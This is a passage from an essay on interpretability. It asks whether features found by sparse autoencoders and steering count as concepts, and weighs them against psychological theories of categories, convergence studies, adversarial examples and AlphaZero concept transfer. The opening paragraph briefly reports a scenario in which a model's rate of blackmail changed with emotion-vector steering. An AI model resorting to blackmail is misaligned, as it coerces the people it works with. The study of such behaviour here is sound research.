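An intervention may be too strong to show what a feature normally does. If a feature's activation normally stays between 0 and 5, and anything below 10 has no effect on the next layer, steering at 20 would have a dramatic effect even though the feature never influences the model in ordinary use. Arad's output score, which raises a feature by ten times the strongest activation present, is open to this objection. So is the preference experiment, whose steering strength of 0.5 was ten times that used for the blackmail results in the table. The blackmail results are more convincing, and they also include a comparison without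 steering. Across six versions of the scenario, the prompts that led to the most blackmail tended to activate "desperate" more and "calm" less, although the prompts also differ in other ways.

Gentle steering can mislead as well. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described the trap in 2023, and two numbers are enough to show it. Suppose that a layer's activity has a part $p$, which is 2 for text about coffee and 0 for other text but which later layers ignore. It also has a part $q$, which makes the model write about coffee when it rises but which is 0 for all ordinary text. The model's normal talk of coffee comes from somewhere else. Now take a feature whose direction points equally along both parts, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

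| State of the model | $p$ | $q$ | Feature's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading other text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading about coffee | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Other text, feature raised to its coffee value | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Coffee text, feature removed | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The feature is active for coffee and inactive otherwise. Raising it to a normal value makes the model write about coffee, and removing it makes the model do so less. It therefore meets both of Freiesleben's conditions, even with the comparisons added. But it plays no part in how the model ordinarily handles coffee, because one half of it carries the information and the other half has the effect.

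A researcher can guard against this by checking whether the altered states ever occur naturally. Here they don't, since $q$ is always 0 without intervention. Changing the two parts separately would also reveal the problem, because only $q$ would have any effect. The emotion vectors are harder to explain away like this, because each of the 35 would need an accidental component of about the right size. But if they mostly share one pleasant-unpleasant dimension, a single accidental component could account for many of them.

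The Tylenol prompts could be used to test more directly whether the "terrified" vector plays a role in the model's normal processing. A researcher could give the model the 8,000-milligram prompt, hold the vector at its level for 1,000 milligrams, and see whether the reply becomes less urgent. If it does, the dose probably affects the reply's urgency through the vector, subject to the same check for unnatural states. If the reply stays urgent, the dose must affect it by another route, regardless of what steering with "terrified" can do.

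### How much of a role is enough

Because of holism, no feature will match the full role that a concept plays in every person's thought. A workable version of the standard has to specify some of the concept's uses in advance and test the feature on those. For coffee, these might include inferring that someone who drinks espresso at midnight will have trouble sleeping, choosing what to offer a tired guest, and knowing what a barista sells. The test prompts should avoid the word "coffee" so that a feature that only detects the letters "coff" can't pass.

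The researcher would also need a control, such as similar questions about beer. Let $\Delta_C$ be the loss of accuracy on the coffee questions when the feature is removed, and $\Delta_K$ the loss on the control questions. The specific contribution of the feature is

$$R=\Delta_C-\Delta_K$$

In an invented example, if removing the feature cut accuracy from 90 to 55 per cent on coffee and from 90 to 85 per cent on beer, $R$ would be 35 − 5 = 30 percentage points. No value of $R$ marks the point where a feature becomes a concept. But a feature that scores well on several kinds of task has a better claim to the name than one that only makes the model say "coffee", and the list of tasks shows what that claim covers.

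A low score would not show that the model lacks the concept, since the concept's role may be spread over many features or not be located in any particular features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that the designer of a rival program criticised for thinking it should get its queen out early. This described the program's play well, although no part of the program contained such a rule.

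Neither the Llama nor the Gemma experiments tested inferences of this kind. Ronge and colleagues discuss an early attempt by Anthropic, in which a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for Bryant, the Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capitals were all active, as expected if the model inferred the city from the player. Ronge and colleagues object that this doesn't show how the features interact. A stricter test would replace the California feature with one for Texas and see whether the answer changed from Sacramento to Austin. A change would show that the feature supports an inference about places, but a model could pass by having learned which capital goes with which state, without representing what makes a city a capital.

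## Whether a feature belongs to a causal theory of its category

Under the causal-theory standard, a feature that only links each state with its capital isn't a concept. To count as a concept, a coffee feature would have to be connected to the model's information about why coffee is bitter and why it keeps people awake. Experiments with people provide good support for the theory theory behind this standard. The evidence about models is mostly about their answers, and much less about their internal features.

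### Categories as explanations

Murphy and Medin used plums and lawnmowers to show that similarity needs constraints, and they proposed that explanatory knowledge supplies them. In one of their examples, a party guest falls into the pool. Other people may conclude that the guest is drunk because drunkenness would explain the fall, even though falling into pools isn't a typical property of drunk people. Rips later suggested that people generally put a thing into whichever category best explains its properties.

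Explanations also include how properties are connected, which a list of typical properties leaves out. Hampton (1997), in *Psychological representations of concepts*, gives the example of birds: people know that birds have wings and fly, and also that birds use their wings to fly. A "theory" in this sense can be that small, and a child can have one without having studied biology.

A causal theory of a category can also help people decide what belongs to it. *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality* (Bloch-Mullins, 2018) describes someone who believes that cats' genes cause their properties. This person will call Sylvester a cat if the same causes seem to produce Sylvester's properties.

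### When cause outweighs appearance

In the 1980s the psychologist Frank Keil told children about animals and objects whose appearance somebody had changed. In one story, doctors shave a raccoon, dye it black, bleach a white stripe down its back and give it a sac of smelly liquid, so that it looks like a skunk. In another, someone paints stripes on a horse until it looks like a zebra. Kindergarten children accepted that the horse had become a zebra, but by the age of eight most thought it was still a horse.

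Keil also described a coffeepot that someone had sawn, sealed and filled with bird food. Older children and adults agreed that it was no longer a coffeepot, so they were not simply reluctant to change a thing's category. They seemed to have different ideas about what determines an animal's kind and what determines an object's kind.

Rips found that adults' judgements of similarity and category can conflict. Participants read about the "sorp", a birdlike creature that lives on a radioactive waste dump, where it loses its feathers and grows four extra legs. They judged that it had become more similar to an insect than to a bird, but was more likely to be a bird. In another study, participants gave the smallest width a pizza could have and the largest width an American quarter could have, then imagined an object with a width halfway between the two. They took into account that pizzas vary in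 size and quarters don't when they judged what the object was, but not when they judged what it was similar to.

The pizza result is weaker evidence for causal theories than the sorp result, because a prototype model can produce it by allowing some categories to vary more than others. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the study in 1994 and found that similarity and category judgements diverged only in a fairly narrow range of situations. Hampton adds that the sorp's appearance also had some effect on how people classified it.

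According to Bloch-Mullins, the psychologist Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues found that when one property causes another, people give the causally fundamental property more weight than the superficial one in sorting items, judging how similar they are and rating how good an example each is. Causal knowledge therefore affects even the similarity judgements that prototype theory starts from.

### Hidden essences

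A child can be sure that a dyed raccoon is still a raccoon without knowing anything about genes. Medin and Andrew Ortony explained this in 1989 with *psychological essentialism*, the view that people believe many categories have a hidden essence that causes their members' visible properties, even when they don't know what the essence is. Most people would admit that they don't know what makes petrol petrol, but they would expect a chemist to know. Their concept of petrol contains a placeholder for the missing explanation. Psychological essentialism is a claim about what people believe, so it can be true even if categories have no essences.

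People don't apply the belief in essences consistently. Hampton told participants about an animal that was born to two normal zebras but came to look and behave like a horse because of a special diet. Two thirds said that it was no longer a zebra. The psychologist Barbara Malt asked people how much H<sub>2</sub>O various liquids contained, and the estimates did not separate the liquids people call water from those they don't. Whether people called a liquid water also depended on where it came from and what they used it for. Hampton suggests that people may believe in essences but know so little about them that they mostly fall back on similarity.

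The essence need not be physical, either. In *Teleology and generics*, Rose, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to categorise creatures after changing one of the creatures' properties. Changing a creature's purpose affected the answers more than changing its biology, behaviour or social properties. An experiment that only contrasts an animal's insides with its appearance could therefore miss what people treat as essential.

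### Rehder's causal models

Bob Rehder turned the theory theory into a model that gives numerical predictions. In one experiment, participants learned about an invented category, Lake Victoria shrimp, whose high levels of the neurotransmitter acetylcholine cause a long-lasting flight response. They then rated new shrimp as members of the category, giving higher ratings to those whose properties better fitted the causal account they had learned.

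In the simplest version of Rehder's model, a category has one cause $C$ and one effect $E$. The cause is present with probability $c$. When it is present, it produces the effect with probability $m$, and something else may produce the effect with probability $b$. This gives

$$P(C)=c,\qquad P(E\mid C)=1-(1-m)(1-b),\qquad P(E\mid \text{no } C)=b$$

An item's score is the probability that the category would produce its combination of properties. Suppose $c=0.8$, $m=0.75$ and $b=0.2$. The effect then has probability 0.8 if the cause is present and 0.2 if it isn't, so it is present in $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ of members. The table compares the scores with those for a category in which the two properties are just as common but unrelated.

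| Item | Causal model | Independent properties |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.544 |
| Cause alone | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256 |
| Effect alone | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.136 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064 |

In both models, a missing cause lowers membership more than a missing effect does, as Ahn's findings would suggest. The models rank the last two items in opposite orders. If the properties are independent, a shrimp with only the effect is a better member than one with neither, because it has one more typical property. In the causal model it is four times worse, because a flight response without its usual cause needs some other explanation.

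Someone who had only noticed how often the two properties occur together would give the same scores, so the scores alone don't show that a person understands which property is the cause. Rehder's participants are less likely to have relied on co-occurrence, because they learned the link from a causal story. A language model, however, may have read about both properties together thousands of times.

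Interventions can separate the two kinds of knowledge. If we see a shrimp with a long flight response, the probability that it has high ACh rises from 0.8 to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. But if a researcher triggers the response with an electric shock, the probability should stay at 0.8, because the shock already explains the response:

$$P(C\mid E)=0.94,\qquad P(C\mid do(E))=0.8$$

Someone who knew only the correlation would have no reason to give a different answer after the shock.

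### How to test a feature

Keil's stories suggest a test in which hidden cause and appearance conflict. A researcher would write four versions of a story, varying an animal's parents and its final appearance separately, and record a raccoon feature's activation at the end of each. These activations are invented:

| | Looks like a raccoon | Looks like a skunk |
|---|---|---|
| Born to raccoons | 0.9 | 0.7 |
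| Born to skunks | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Changing the parents lowers the average activation by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2. Changing the appearance lowers it by only 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4, so this feature depends more on parentage than on appearance. The stories should mention raccoons and skunks equally often and in both orders, since the feature might otherwise just respond to the word "raccoon". The coffeepot story is a useful control because a feature that only encoded what a thing used to be would give the wrong result there.

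The same design would work for deception. In one story, a seller who knows a car has faulty brakes tells the buyer they are fine. In the other, a mechanic has misled the seller, who says the same thing. A deception feature should respond more strongly to the seller's words in the first story, because the difference lies in what caused them.

A feature could pass these tests without being connected to the rest of a theory, so the researcher also has to check whether it is linked to features that represent causes and effects. Suppose a model is given a passage about a guest who drank four cups of coffee after dinner, and it predicts that the guest will sleep badly. If a caffeine feature supports this prediction, turning the feature down should make the prediction less likely but have little effect on whether the model says the coffee was hot. If both answers change, the feature probably contributes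 to everything the model writes about coffee.

The test also has to distinguish causes from features that merely occur together. A researcher could describe an invented animal like Rehder's shrimp, so that the model can't rely on remembered facts, and compare its inferences about the cause when the effect occurs naturally and when somebody produces it. If the inferences differ, the researcher could remove the model's feature for the cause and see whether the difference disappears. The altered activity should stay within its normal range, as in any steering experiment.

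### What models answer

Several studies have asked language models versions of the psychologists' questions. *You are what you're for* (Zhang, She and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 and BLOOM on transformation stories like Keil's. A thing's purpose and material affected the models' answers more than its appearance did, and when all three varied, purpose mattered more than material. This pattern resembles the one Rose and colleagues found in people, and suggests that a system can learn to give essentialist answers from text alone.

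In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) put some of the original questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 answered that the altered raccoon was still a raccoon, because of its genes, and that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder. GPT-3.5 called the animal both a skunk and a raccoon. Both models answered that a round object three inches wide was more likely to be a quarter than a pizza, although GPT-4 added that it might be an oversized novelty quarter.

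GPT-4 was also sensitive to some causal relations between categories. Like people, it judged a property of carrots more likely to carry over to rabbits than the reverse, since rabbits eat carrots. But it relied on overall similarity when the property itself should have mattered more. People think that if poodles can bite through wire, German shepherds very probably can too. They find the same conclusion less convincing when the premise is about dobermanns, presumably because a dobermann's strong bite is less surprising, whereas GPT-4 judged the argument from dobermanns to be stronger.

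Han and colleagues present these answers only as illustrations and warn that GPT-4's training text probably included some of the questions. The raccoon story is famous enough that a model could have learned the answer along with the question.

Musker and Pavlick (2023) tested a causal theory of household objects in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*. According to this theory, an object's history affects what it can do mainly through its physical structure, and a user's goal matters mainly through what the user does. For example, if we know exactly how a mop is built, it should matter little whether anybody meant to make a mop.

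The psychologist Sergio Chaigneau and colleagues tested the theory on people in 2004, and Musker and Pavlick reused their stories. In one, Jane attaches a bundle of thick cloth to a stick to wipe up water, and John later uses it on another spill. Other versions change one factor at a time, for example by replacing the cloth with plastic bags. The questions were whether John would succeed, whether the story illustrated the function of a mop, and whether it was right to call the object a mop. There were similar stories about pencils and whistles.

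| | Correlation with people's answers | Predicted order of importance (of 6 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, rating scale | 0.67 | 3 |
| GPT-3, yes or no | 0.81 | 4 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 0.88 | Not reported |
| GPT-4, rating scale | 0.92 | Not reported |

The six comparisons set history against structure, and goal against action, for each of the three questions. GPT-3's yes-or-no answers correlated with people's at 0.81 but went against the theory in two of the six comparisons, so a high correlation isn't enough. Musker and Pavlick give this count only for GPT-3, but they report that GPT-4's answers closely matched people's and fitted the theory well. They hesitate to infer human-like processing even from GPT-4's success.

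*Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026) tested whether models distinguish what is true of a thing because of its kind from what is merely common. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated "airplanes have wings" 2.9, or 2.6 with "because they are airplanes" added. Adding the same words to the statement that airplanes have passengers lowered its rating from 1.8 to 0.6.

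Hu and colleagues used 208 such statements. For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, they measured the cosine similarity between the thing and the property. Similarity was higher for properties that belong to the kind, but the difference largely disappeared once they controlled for how common each property was. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings instead. With the same control, GPT-3.5 barely made the distinction and GPT-4 made it clearly. Part of the improvement could come from the change of method, since cosine similarity may not reveal everything a model has learned.

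Image classifiers are harder to test this way, because a photograph doesn't show an animal's parents. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that classifiers tended to label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Outline and skin are both part of an animal's appearance, so this experiment doesn't test appearance against cause. Keil's test would need a model that can also take the animal's history as input.

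### What happens inside them

None of these answers reveals which features produced them. An *attribution graph* can help, because it maps how features influence one another while a model processes a particular prompt. Researchers first train a substitute for parts of the model, made of sparse features much like those of an SAE. They also hold fixed which earlier words the model draws on at each point. The influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then

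$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. If a caffeine feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to a sleeplessness feature, it adds 0.6 to that feature's input.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas linked Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model was using the state to find the capital.

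Another of their examples is closer to a causal theory, because suppressing the features for a cause changed which effect the model predicted. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. The reported symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and those features promoted "visual disturbances", another symptom of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's answer changed to decreased appetite.

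This is the best evidence here that a feature can be part of something like a theory, but it doesn't establish that the model represents pre-eclampsia as a *cause*. The links in the graph run from symptoms to disease and then to another symptom, which is the order of the inference, whereas in the patient the disease causes all the symptoms. A model that had learned only which symptoms textbooks list under each disease could have the same graph.

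In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) studied everyday causal reasoning in general, not categories. They gave 142 people and 46 models short problems, such as whether coffee on a table gets warmer or colder when somebody turns on the stove. For coffee, 79 per cent of people correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1 per cent did for stew, which was also on the table. The models made many of the same mistakes.

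To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words. In each problem, they changed either a relation that affected the answer, for example by replacing north with south, or a detail that didn't, for example by replacing a painting with a mountain. They then copied each head's activity from the changed problem into the original one and measured the effect on the answer. Some heads were more sensitive to relations and others to details. Removing the heads most sensitive to details made the model's answers much less like people's. Removing those most sensitive to relations had less effect than removing heads at random.

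A causal link found with coffee may therefore fail with stew, so a fair test needs several examples. A test that required reasoning to ignore such details entirely would be too strict, because people would fail it too. The result may also not extend to the strongest models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 solved 90 and 87 per cent of the problems, compared with 71 per cent for people, but Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine the internals of either model.

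These studies did not run several of the most direct tests. None recorded a raccoon feature's activation during Keil's stories or checked whether a category feature follows Rehder's scores. None removed a cause feature to see whether a model could still distinguish a naturally occurring effect from one that somebody produces.

### How much theory a concept needs

Critics complain that "theory" is so vague that almost any belief about coffee could count as part of a theory of coffee. Rehder's model partly resolves this problem because it defines exactly which properties are linked and how strongly. But an experimenter must first choose the properties. For coffee, a researcher would have to decide whether to include roasting, caffeine's effect on the brain or the price of beans, much as someone applying the functional-role standard has to choose which uses count.

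Bloch-Mullins raises a different problem with experiments like Rehder's, which mostly use properties that are either present or absent. Suppose we believe that teenagers' hormones make them roll their eyes and slam doors. We then know to look for eye-rolling, but not whether one eye roll an hour is enough to count. Bloch-Mullins argues that we settle this by judging how similar a person's behaviour is to that of other teenagers. Features have the same problem because their activations come in degrees. To decide whether a caffeine feature counts as "present", a researcher needs to test several activation levels and can't set the threshold from causal knowledge alone.

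Many people also know very little about causes. They use the concept of petrol without knowing any chemistry, and Malt's participants could not use H₂O to tell what counts as water. Defenders can reply that a placeholder for the unknown cause is enough, or, as Bloch-Mullins suggests, that people fill gaps from general knowledge. Both replies make the standard easier to meet. If a placeholder is enough, a feature that tracks an animal's parentage rather than its looks could qualify, even if the model had no features for genes.

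Some concepts don't belong to a causal theory. Nothing causes 7 to be odd, and Wednesday follows Tuesday by convention. A lack of causal links doesn't disqualify a feature for odd numbers from being a concept, so the standard can't apply to every concept. It is much more useful for animals, diseases, tools and motives, where people expect the visible properties to have an explanation.

A single feature may also be too small a unit. The theory that connects coffee with sleeplessness involves caffeine, drinking, the time of day and the body, and a model may spread each of these over many features. Lindsey and colleagues had to group related features by hand to make their graphs readable. A researcher could test such a group by removing all the caffeine features at once. Since an attribution graph describes only one prompt, the researcher could also check that the same links appear across many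 prompts. If the links hold, the coffee feature belongs to a causal theory even though it doesn't contain one.

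## Whether a model's concepts have to be human ones

Every test so far compares a feature with human judgments about what is similar, which examples are typical or what causes what. But a model might group things in a way that no person does and still get useful results. Its features would then fail these tests only because the model differs from us.

The simplest argument for requiring a model's concepts to be human ones is that explanations are for people. If a researcher labels a feature "deception", readers will infer whatever they normally infer from that word, and they will be misled if the feature doesn't support those inferences. This is a good argument about labels, but it leaves open whether a feature that no existing word fits could still be a concept.

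Another argument, which also applies to features without labels, is that models may arrive at much the same categories as people because they learn from human writing and photographs, and from the same world that people live in.

### Whether models converge on human categories

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between image and text models, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) predicts from this that more capable models should also come to resemble the human brain.

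The most detailed recent evidence comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 everyday kinds of object. For each model, they measured how similar every pair of photographs was in the layer before the output, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a weight of zero or more on each dimension. Photographs of animals might have high weights on one dimension, for example, and photographs of red things on another.

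They then matched each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model. If $w$ and $w'$ list the weights of two matched dimensions, their agreement is

$$s(w,w')=\frac{(w\cdot w')^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert w'\rVert^2}$$

A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 models, corrected for chance. The highest score was 0.54. Repeated decompositions of the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached about 64 per cent of the achievable maximum.

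The more universal dimensions were much easier for people to understand. Raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common property in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal. In 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, they saw a common object or idea, sometimes with a common appearance as well.

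Models with more universal dimensions also predicted human judgements better. When people chose the odd one out of three pictures, a model's average universality correlated at 0.76 with how well it predicted their choices. The correlation was 0.74 for predicting activity in a part of the macaque brain that helps recognise objects. Still, the more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted only 42 per cent of people's choices on average, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent for guessing. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that no model could predict more than about 68 per cent of judgements of this kind, because people disagree with each other. It found that representations from Llama 3 70B also fell short of that limit.

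This is good evidence that the dimensions vision models share are mostly human-like, but much of what the models represent isn't shared. Removing a model-specific dimension distorted a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. The choice of photographs probably also favored human categories, since every photograph showed a kind of object that people have a name for. Universality did not rise with a model's size or its accuracy at classifying images, which counts against the claim that capability drives convergence.

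Other results depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that common measures rise merely because networks are wider or deeper. Mahner and colleagues summarise the agreement that remains after correcting for this as mainly about which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds agreement about the overall arrangement of items, but much less when the measure requires distances to match. This fits Shani and colleagues' finding that language models recover human category boundaries better than they recover how typical items are of their category.

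*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, so part of the similarity must come from their common design. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in how they processed the input and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. So a high similarity score between two language models is weak evidence that they share concepts, let alone human ones. Shared design can't explain the vision result, though, because untrained networks scored near zero on Mahner's measure.

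### Predictive patterns that people don't see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. In a famous case, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with even more confidence after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that such failures come from patterns that are useful for prediction. Suppose that $y$ is 1 for pictures of cats and −1 for other pictures, and that $f(x)$ is a feature's response to picture $x$, centred on zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as $y$, and robust if this remains true after the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker could make:

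$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. To show that networks learn such features, the researchers altered pictures just enough to make a network misclassify them, for example by mistaking a dog for a cat. They labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures alone. Almost all the labels looked wrong to people. Yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the invisible alterations must have contained real information about cats.

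A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), complicates this explanation by proposing that adversarial examples arise largely from superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the networks were fooled, and training them to resist attacks changed the amount of superposition.

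Packing could matter because many small overlaps add up. Suppose the gibbon direction has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 100 other feature directions. Raising all 100 features by only 0.05 raises the gibbon reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Each of the 100 could be a familiar feature such as fur or leaves, so fooling a network doesn't show that it uses non-human concepts.

Both explanations may be right. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that a network trained to resist attacks drops its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. In artificial data where the researchers knew every feature, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. The retraining experiment remains the better evidence for patterns people miss, although some of these may be faint versions of patterns people would recognise if they were stronger.

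### Boge's functional concept proxies

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that networks have something less than concepts and may still outperform humans by using it. Boge starts from a modest account of concepts. Having a concept of one colour requires a concept of a contrasting colour, as well as concepts of other properties, such as shapes, that can be combined with colour concepts. Concepts must also be stable enough to reuse and flexible enough to gain new connections. Some animals can meet these requirements. Alex, a parrot studied by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, could answer questions about whether unfamiliar objects had the same colour or shape.

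Boge then defines a *functional concept proxy*, relative to a set of tasks, as something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in all of those tasks, but not in some task outside the set. The first requirement resembles Freiesleben's manipulation condition, and for it Boge cites a 2018 experiment on a network that generates pictures. When the researchers switched off units that matched trees, trees disappeared from the pictures.

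The negative half of Boge's argument rests on the mistakes networks make. The same experiment found units that produced flaws, such as greyish-violet smudges. Boge reasons that if smudges are as meaningful to the network as beds, it has probably learned correlations between pixels and has no concept of a bed. Boge also uses adversarial examples to support this view, comparing the network to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up. Boge finds it contrived to say that such an officer has alien concepts.

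The last step is that proxies can succeed where people lack the relevant concept. The network SciNet learned to predict a pendulum's position from its past positions. Of its three central units, one tracked the spring constant in the pendulum's equation, another tracked the damping, and the third was barely active. Researchers could recognise these quantities because physicists already had concepts of them. If physicists had lacked those concepts, the network would have predicted just as well, but nobody could have said what its units represented. Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

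The definition classifies too much as a mere proxy. Everyone's concepts fail in some cases, and a person who has never heard of ristretto still has the concept of coffee. Boge therefore needs to show failures of a particular kind, and it isn't clear that the smudges qualify. The researchers improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused the flaws, which suggests that those units were separate from the ones for beds. If so, the flaws are evidence of a problem with the network's training more than with its concept of a bed.

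Boge also doubts that a network trained towards one fixed objective can keep enriching its concepts. This objection is weaker now, as Boge expected it might become. Given a story about a disguised raccoon, GPT-4 connected the animal with its genes, although its training data may have included the story. Language models also routinely combine familiar ideas in new sentences.

The last step still holds despite these objections because, as Boge points out, the problem would arise even if networks had full concepts. However, the examples all involve quantities that physicists had already named. The case would be stronger with an example of a concept that a network has and people lack.

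### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for a non-human concept. AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found strong correspondences between its representations and many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game.

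A more recent result suggests that the resemblance can fade in a network's deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. The deeper layers might use non-human concepts or hold the human ones in a form that is harder to read.

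Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for the non-human ones directly. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the network's activity $t$ moves into the better and the worse line. They looked for the sparsest vector $v$ that scored the better line at least as high at every step:

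$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \geq\ v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for all } t$$

A vector of zeros would meet this condition trivially, so in practice the better line has to score higher by some margin. They reversed the inequality when the plan seemed to avoid something instead of pursuing it.

Most of the resulting vectors were useless for teaching people, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero disagreed with the final one on at least 80 per cent of the concept's example positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then trained the earlier version on some of the examples and checked whether it improved on the rest. To test for novelty, they kept a vector only if they could rebuild it more accurately from activity on AlphaZero's games than on human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of those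 left. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
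| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still stand better, a sacrifice that would have failed without that pawn move. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster was surprised to see the two combined in a position where human principles advise against it.

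The improvement is less certain than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, an ordinary standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3. The gain may still be real, but it is much smaller relative to its standard error than reported.

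The study also had no control group of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues compared concept examples with random AlphaZero positions when training the earlier version of the program, which learned more from the concept examples, but they made no such comparison with people. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for less natural moves, though they think experienced players are less susceptible to this.

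Even so, the study offers a test that doesn't depend on an existing human concept. A feature passes if examples chosen with it help a learner solve new cases more than other good examples do. The researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for a concept had in common, so these vectors might well have failed a coherence test with human raters.

### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters had no name for what they were learning. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and models will often need new names for concepts. It adds that even where their concepts seem to match, careful inspection would probably reveal differences that an existing word would hide.

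*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) shows how to add such a word to a language model. The researchers give the model one new token and put it into ordinary requests, such as a request for an answer of the new kind. They adjust only the token's embedding until the model produces the desired kind of text. They can then ask the model what the word means, and test its description by substituting it for the word and seeing whether the model behaves the same way.

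Some of the descriptions work but make no sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a case where researchers trained a word to produce single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking it for "a lack answer" made its answers much shorter. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

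The "lack" example partly answers Boge's worry that networks could not tell us what they have learned. The model described its own behaviour accurately, but a reader who didn't test the description would have dismissed it as nonsense. The example also shows why the functional-role standard must specify whose use of a word counts, since "lack" functions as "brief" for this model but not for any English speaker. However, the researchers chose the concept of a single-sentence answer, and the method has so far done more to teach models human concepts than to give people words for a model's own concepts.

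### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

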